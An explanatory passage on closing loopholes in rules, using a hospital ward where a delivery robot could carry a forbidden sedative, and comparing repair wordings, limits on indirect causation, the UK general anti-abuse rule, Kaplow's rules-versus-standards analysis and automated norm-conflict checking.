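Even an accurate list of stakeholders goes out of date, as do the names in a list-based rule. *A Taxonomy of Stakeholders* recommends keeping a model of the stakeholders throughout a system's development, so that the requirements change when the stakeholders do. For the ward, this means reviewing the list whenever the hospital buys a machine, hires a contractor or changes a delivery route.

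## How should a rule be rewritten once a gap is found?

The ward's managers now know that the delivery robot can take the sedative to the patient and that their rule does not protect the patient in the next bed. The table compares six ways to repair the rule.

| Repair | Wording on the ward | Closes the delivery-robot route? | Protects the next bed? | Legitimate work it blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
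| Add the missing party | "Neither the nursing robot nor the delivery robot may hand or carry the sedative to the patient" | yes, if the delivery robot can tell what is on its tray | no | almost none |
| Describe the party by function | "No machine that moves medicines may supply the patient with the sedative" | yes | no | a drip pump that a nurse has set up |
| Forbid the outcome | "The patient must not have the sedative, whoever supplies it" | yes | no | a nurse giving a prescribed dose |
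| Add "directly or indirectly" or "cause or permit" | "The nursing robot must not directly or indirectly cause the patient to have the sedative" | yes | no | fetching a prescribed dose for a nurse |
| Switch to default prohibition | "The nursing robot may only fetch drugs, page nurses and hand drugs to nurses" | yes, unless somebody else loads the tray | yes, against the nursing robot | anything not on the list, such as bringing a glass of water |
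| Add a purpose clause | the old rule, plus "nobody may arrange to defeat its purpose, which is that patients get sedatives only from a nurse" | yes, if whoever judges the case agrees | yes, on the same condition | nothing outright, but staff may avoid doubtful cases |

Four of the repairs leave the neighbour unprotected because they change who is bound or what is forbidden, but not who might receive the drug. The managers can add that protection to any of them by replacing "the patient" with "anyone in a bed".

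The easiest repair is to name the delivery robot in the rule. But the robot carries whatever is in its tray, so it cannot follow a rule about sedatives until somebody fits it with a scanner. The managers will also have to edit the list again when the ward buys a drone. A rule that describes intermediaries by function covers the drone from its first day, much as the Affiliates Rule covered new subsidiaries, but it does not cover a porter.

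Forbidding the outcome also covers the porter, and the managers can still allow the nurse to give sedatives by forbidding only "a sedative that no nurse gave", as they did in the planning model. That is enough for a program that schedules the whole ward, but not for a robot that plans only its own moves or a hospital that wants to know who was at fault, because the rule does not identify who must prevent the outcome.

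Default prohibition suits a machine with few tasks, but each new permission needs care. Allowing the nursing robot to load breakfast trays, for example, would reopen the route. Default prohibition would be harder to apply to pharmacists, porters and visitors, because the managers could hardly list everything those people may do.

### Why a ban on all indirect causing goes too far

A rule against causing something "directly or indirectly" needs no list of intermediaries, but it forbids too much, because almost every act influences what others do. For the sedative to reach the patient at noon, a doctor had to prescribe it, a pharmacist had to stock the cupboard, a technician had to charge the delivery robot and a manager had to schedule its round. All four indirectly caused the patient to have the drug at noon, as did the nursing robot, but the managers want to stop only the nursing robot.

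"Permit" widens the ban further, because it also covers people who could have prevented the outcome. A visitor who saw the tray go past and said nothing has arguably permitted the delivery.

Lawmakers usually narrow such a ban with one or more of four limits. Each gives a machine something different to compute.

| Limit | The act counts only if | What a machine has to compute | What the limit can miss |
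|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | the agent knew the outcome would follow | whether the outcome follows in the agent's own model | an agent whose model leaves out the noon round |
| Foreseeability | a sensible agent would have expected it | the outcome's probability in a shared model, compared with a threshold | many small risks |
| Purpose | the agent acted in order to bring it about | whether the agent would still choose the act if it no longer had that result | an agent with another reason for the same act |
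| Substantial contribution | the act made the outcome much more likely | the probability with the act minus the probability without it | an act that somebody else would have done anyway |

Knowledge is the easiest condition to check, because the machine only has to search its own model. But the less a machine knows, the more easily it passes. If a designer leaves the delivery robot's timetable out of the nursing robot's model, the nursing robot passes, and so would both robots in Asimov's divided murder.

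Foreseeability avoids this by using a model that the agent's designer does not control. Somebody then has to build that model and choose a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 50 per cent, and the nursing robot often leaves sedatives on a table, with a 1 per cent chance each time that a visitor gives one to a patient. Each act is far below the threshold, but after 100 of them the chance that a visitor has given a patient a sedative at least once is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. The test would therefore have to cover the robot's habits as well as its individual acts.

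A designer can test for purpose by removing the link between the tray and the patient from the model and running the planner again. If the robot stops loading the tray, delivery was the purpose. If it still loads the tray, perhaps to free its gripper, delivery was a side effect. This test works for a planner with an explicit goal. A learning agent has no such goal to inspect, so the designer would have to infer its purpose from how it behaves when the tray no longer reaches the patient.

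Requiring a substantial contribution separates the nursing robot from the pharmacist. Let p₁ be the probability, if the agent acts, that the patient gets a sedative that no nurse gave, and let p₀ be the same probability if the agent does not act. In an invented example, the robot raises the probability from 0.02 to 0.95 by loading the tray, so p₁ − p₀ = 0.93. The pharmacist raises it only from 0 to 0.02 by stocking the cupboard. The calculation requires predicting what everybody else would have done, and it fails in the case of the spare dose, where p₀ is already 0.95 and the robot's contribution is zero.

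None of these limits exempts a nursing robot that fetches a prescribed dose for the nurse. The robot knows that the patient will get the drug, intends it and contributes substantially, so if the forbidden outcome is "the patient has the sedative", it breaks the rule on all four tests. The managers therefore have to define the outcome correctly first, as "the patient has a sedative that no nurse gave", and use the limits only to decide who is responsible for it. For the robots, foreseeability and substantial contribution seem the best pair, since neither depends on what a designer chose to leave out of one machine's model. Purpose matters more for somebody like Ines, whom the hospital might want to punish.

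### The United Kingdom's general anti-abuse rule

Tax authorities have long faced people who set up intermediaries faster than legislators can write rules about them. In December 2010 the British government asked Graham Aaronson, a barrister, to study whether the country needed a general rule against avoidance. His November 2011 report recommended a narrow rule aimed at abusive schemes, according to guidance from HMRC (2020), the tax authority. Parliament adopted the general anti-abuse rule (GAAR) in the *Finance Act 2013*.

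In an invented case, Rowan owns and directs a company. Instead of paying him a salary of £200,000, the company pays the money into a trust. The trust acts as his intermediary: it lends him the money and never requires repayment. Rowan declares no income, because he has only borrowed the money.

The Act's test has three steps:

1. Does the arrangement produce a tax advantage, such as a smaller bill, a repayment or a delay?
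2. Would it be reasonable to conclude that getting this advantage was the main purpose, or one of the main purposes?
3. Is the arrangement one that "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action"?

Lawyers call the last step the double reasonableness test. HMRC has to show that nobody could reasonably think Rowan's scheme is reasonable, so it is not enough for a judge to think it unreasonable.

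Under the Act, judges must consider all the circumstances, including whether the results fit the policy behind the tax provisions, whether any steps are contrived or abnormal, and whether the scheme is meant to exploit a shortcoming in the law. One warning sign is taxable income far below economic income, unless Parliament anticipated that result. Rowan has £200,000 to spend but no taxable income. Following an established practice that HMRC had accepted may help the taxpayer.

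The Act's definition of "arrangements" covers any understanding or series of transactions, whether or not a court could enforce it. Because the Act uses this definition instead of a list of intermediaries, Rowan gains nothing by replacing the trust with a partnership or a cousin.

If HMRC proves that the scheme is abusive, it can make "just and reasonable" adjustments, such as taxing the loan as salary. There is also a penalty of 60 per cent of the advantage, so if the scheme had saved Rowan £80,000, he would owe that sum and a further £48,000. He is liable for the penalty even if an accountant sends in the return, provided he knew or ought to have known that the return relied on the scheme. The words "ought to have known" matter because a test of actual knowledge alone would reward people for staying ignorant.

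The Act also lets the trust claim a matching reduction within 12 months of the final adjustment if it has already paid tax on the same money. Secondary adjustments like this can affect people who took no part in the scheme, but they cannot increase anyone's tax.

### The advisory panel's record

HMRC generally cannot apply the general anti-abuse rule (GAAR) until an advisory panel has considered the arrangements or equivalent ones. HMRC's commissioners appoint the panel, and its *General Anti-Abuse Rule (GAAR) Advisory Panel* page lists six members. The panel approves HMRC's guidance on the rule, and three of its members consider each case. They may conclude that the scheme was a reasonable course of action, that it was not, or that they cannot tell. Courts must take their opinion into account but need not follow it.

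The procedure is slow compared with a machine. HMRC referred the case in the GAAR Advisory Panel's *Redacted and sub-panel approved version of Opinion Notice* (2024) on 18 April 2024, and the opinion is dated 29 October, just over six months later.

A minister told Parliament in April 2019 that every opinion from the General Anti-Abuse Rule (GAAR) panel so far had favoured HMRC, as Tax Adviser's *A review of cases that have gone to the GAAR panel* (2022) reports. This early record is evidence against the prediction in Tax Research UK's *The new General Anti-Abuse Rule panel is all from the tax profession* (2013) that experts from private practice and the tax departments of large companies would tolerate more avoidance than the public would.

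By June 2022, the panel had published 19 opinions. At least 80 per cent concerned contrived employment schemes, many of them ways for owners to take cash out of their companies tax-free. In a 2021 opinion, the panel found that Parliament had not intended loans like Rowan's to escape tax. HMRC had sent more than 3,700 notices applying the panel's opinions, because it can use one opinion against many people who bought the same scheme.

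But HMRC chooses which cases to refer, so an unbroken run of wins may show only that it referred easy ones. The public record is also incomplete, because HMRC publishes an opinion only if it can anonymise it (*Tax avoidance*, 2017). And nobody can count the schemes that advisers never sold because they feared the rule.

In April 2022 the GAAR Advisory Panel sided with a taxpayer in a case about a tax on loans that closely held companies make to their owners. The tax applies when a loan is still outstanding more than nine months after the end of the company's year. The opinion's title describes the method as repayment "through transactions involving group companies" (GAAR Advisory Panel, 2022). According to the law firm Pinsent Masons (2022), the panel found that the arrangements went against the policy of the law and exploited a shortcoming in it, but were still a reasonable course of action.

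That could be the tolerance that Tax Research UK feared, or the double reasonableness test working as Parliament wrote it. The taxpayer's win before the panel may also be incomplete. The GAAR Advisory Panel's (2018) terms of reference exclude other challenges to a scheme, so HMRC can still argue that the scheme fails under the ordinary tax rules.

In an opinion of 29 July 2026, the GAAR Advisory Panel (2026) rejected another pay scheme, in which dual payments disguised people's earnings.

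### Do purpose clauses make the law too uncertain?

People usually object to a clause like the GAAR because they cannot tell in advance what it forbids. The 2022 opinion supports this objection, since the panel approved the scheme even though two of the three main circumstances in the Act's list pointed to abuse. Tax Adviser complained that the published opinions were so similar that they gave little help to anybody outside employment schemes.

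Courts can also read a purpose clause more narrowly than the authorities expect. An Irish company, Burlington, bought a debt claim in the administration of Lehman Brothers' English business. A tax treaty exempted the interest from British tax, unless one of the main purposes of the purchase was to "take advantage of" the exemption. HMRC argued that Burlington would have had no reason to buy the claim without the exemption. Solicitors Journal's *HMRC v Burlington Loan Management* explains that the Court of Appeal gave the phrase a narrower meaning and rejected this argument. According to Singh (2026), in *HMRC's appeal dismissed*, two tribunals had already decided for Burlington, so it took three rounds of litigation to establish what the phrase meant.

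Lawmakers can't always rely on judges to apply a law's purpose when no clause states it. British courts do interpret tax statutes in light of their purpose, following a case called *Ramsay*. But Tax Journal's *When Ramsay does not rescue HMRC* describes a provision that gives a limited liability partnership a particular tax treatment if it carries on a business with a view to profit. HMRC wanted the tribunal to consider why the partnership was in business, and the tribunal refused because the provision contained no purpose test. The case suggests that lawmakers who want a purpose test should write one into the statute, though Tax Journal expected HMRC to appeal.

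The GAAR reduces the uncertainty by putting the burden of proof on HMRC and protecting practices HMRC had accepted. Most people who are paid a salary and file an honest return never need to think about the rule. The doubt mainly affects people whose tax arrangements are close to what the rule prohibits. Some legislators may want these people to worry, but some of them are honest.

A purpose clause would work for the ward's staff. A small committee could decide whether Ines had used Paul to get around the rule, and the clause would apply to her even though no rule about sedatives applies to him. The nursing robot cannot wait for a committee at five to twelve, so it needs a condition that it can check before it loads the tray.

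### Kaplow's comparison of rules and standards

*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) analyses the choice between a rule and a standard in terms of cost. In Kaplow's sense, a rule such as "Only a nurse may give a sedative" has its content set before people act. With a standard such as "Staff must supply sedatives responsibly", whoever judges the case decides afterwards what it requires.

A rule typically costs more to write, because its author has to work out the answers in advance. A standard usually costs more to use, because people have to work out what it requires each time they act, and judges have to do so again if there is a dispute. Precise rules are therefore better value when the same question comes up often. If a rule takes W more hours to write than a standard but saves t hours each time somebody uses it, it is cheaper after n uses when

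n > W / t

Suppose the managers would spend 40 hours on a precise rule and 4 on a standard, so W is 36 hours. Applying the rule takes a minute and applying the standard takes ten, so t is 9 minutes. The rule takes less total time after 36 × 60 / 9 = 240 uses. A ward that gives 20 sedatives a day reaches that number in 12 days. A question that comes up once a year, such as who may give sedatives during a fire evacuation, would take 240 years to reach it, so the managers should write a standard.

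Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to follow a rule when they can easily find out what it requires, whereas under a standard they may guess wrongly or not bother. This argument is stronger for the nursing robot, which can follow a precise rule but may have no sensible way to interpret "responsibly".

He also separates the timing of a law from its complexity, since a rule can have many exceptions and a judge can apply a standard crudely. Critics who call rules over-inclusive and under-inclusive may only be objecting to simple rules. If the managers added an exception for the drip pump to the ban on machines that supply sedatives, the ban would stop blocking the pump and would still be a rule.

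The calculation for the ward leaves out people who study a rule to get round it. They can use a precise boundary to stay just outside the rule, as a company does when it sells shares until it holds 49 per cent to avoid the 50 per cent threshold. The managers might then have to rewrite the rule repeatedly. If every rewrite took 36 hours and somebody found a new gap after every 240 uses, the precise rule would save no time.

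It therefore makes sense to use both, as British tax law does. The managers could give the robots a precise ban on sedatives not given by a nurse, and give the staff a purpose clause for arrangements nobody foresaw. If the committee repeatedly condemns the same arrangement, the managers can turn its decisions into another precise rule.

### Checking the repaired rule

A repair can block work that another rule requires. For example, a new ban on machines supplying sedatives would conflict with an older rule that the nursing robot must hand each patient every drug on the chart.

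Kollingbaum, Vasconcelos and colleagues, in *Managing Conflict Resolution in Norm-Regulated Environments*, describe a program that looks for such conflicts whenever somebody adds a norm. A prohibition and an obligation conflict if three conditions hold:

1. Some agent, role and action fall under both.
2. The constraints in both, such as limits on place or quantity, can be true together.
3. Both are in force at the same time.

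The program resolves a conflict by adding a constraint to one of the norms, which removes the overlap. On the ward, it could change the older rule to "every drug on the chart except sedatives". It could instead exempt drugs on the chart from the new ban, which would undo most of the repair. A policy written in advance determines which norm the program constrains. The policy might favour the newer norm, the one from the higher authority or the more specific one. An earlier version of the program always narrowed the prohibition, to leave agents as free as possible, so it would have reopened the managers' gap.

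Cutting back a prohibition to fit an obligation can remove most of it. In one example, an agent must deploy a sensor in a rectangle where x runs from 10 to 50 and y from 5 to 45. A prohibition covers the rectangle where x runs from 5 to 60 and y from 15 to 40. If positions are whole numbers, the prohibition covers 56 × 26 = 1,456 of them, and 41 × 26 = 1,066 of those also fall under the obligation. The program removes these 1,066 positions from the prohibition, almost three quarters of the total, and leaves 390.

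Much of that loss may be unnecessary. Kollingbaum and colleagues treat the obligation as applying to every position in its rectangle, though they acknowledge that an obligation normally requires an agent to act only once. Placing the sensor at height 10, where nothing forbids it, would satisfy both norms without changing either. It is worth checking whether the agent can already comply before letting a program shrink a prohibition.

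The program can also find conflicts that pass through another agent. A designer declares that one agent may delegate an action to another, which carries out different actions in its place. Any norm on the original action then transfers to the new agent and its actions. If the designer declares that the nursing robot can delegate handing over to the delivery robot, which does it by carrying a tray, the ban on handing over becomes a ban on the delivery robot carrying the tray. The program then reports a conflict with the delivery robot's permission to carry everything. This would have exposed the original loophole, but only after somebody had thought of the delivery robot and declared the connection.

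The managers therefore need to repeat the search for routes after each repair, including the version with an unnamed agent, and confirm that the nurse can still give a prescribed dose. The new wording may also have weaknesses. Once the rule forbids only "a sedative that no nurse gave", its effect depends heavily on what counts as "gave". If the ward is short of staff, one nurse might press a button that sends out twenty trays at once, and somebody will have to decide whether she gave all twenty doses.

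Even a general clause needs this kind of maintenance. The GAAR doesn't list schemes or intermediaries, but it does list the taxes it covers, and value added tax is still not among them. Parliament extended the rule to National Insurance contributions in 2014, the apprenticeship levy in 2016 and two top-up taxes in 2023. It also added special procedures for partnerships in 2021.
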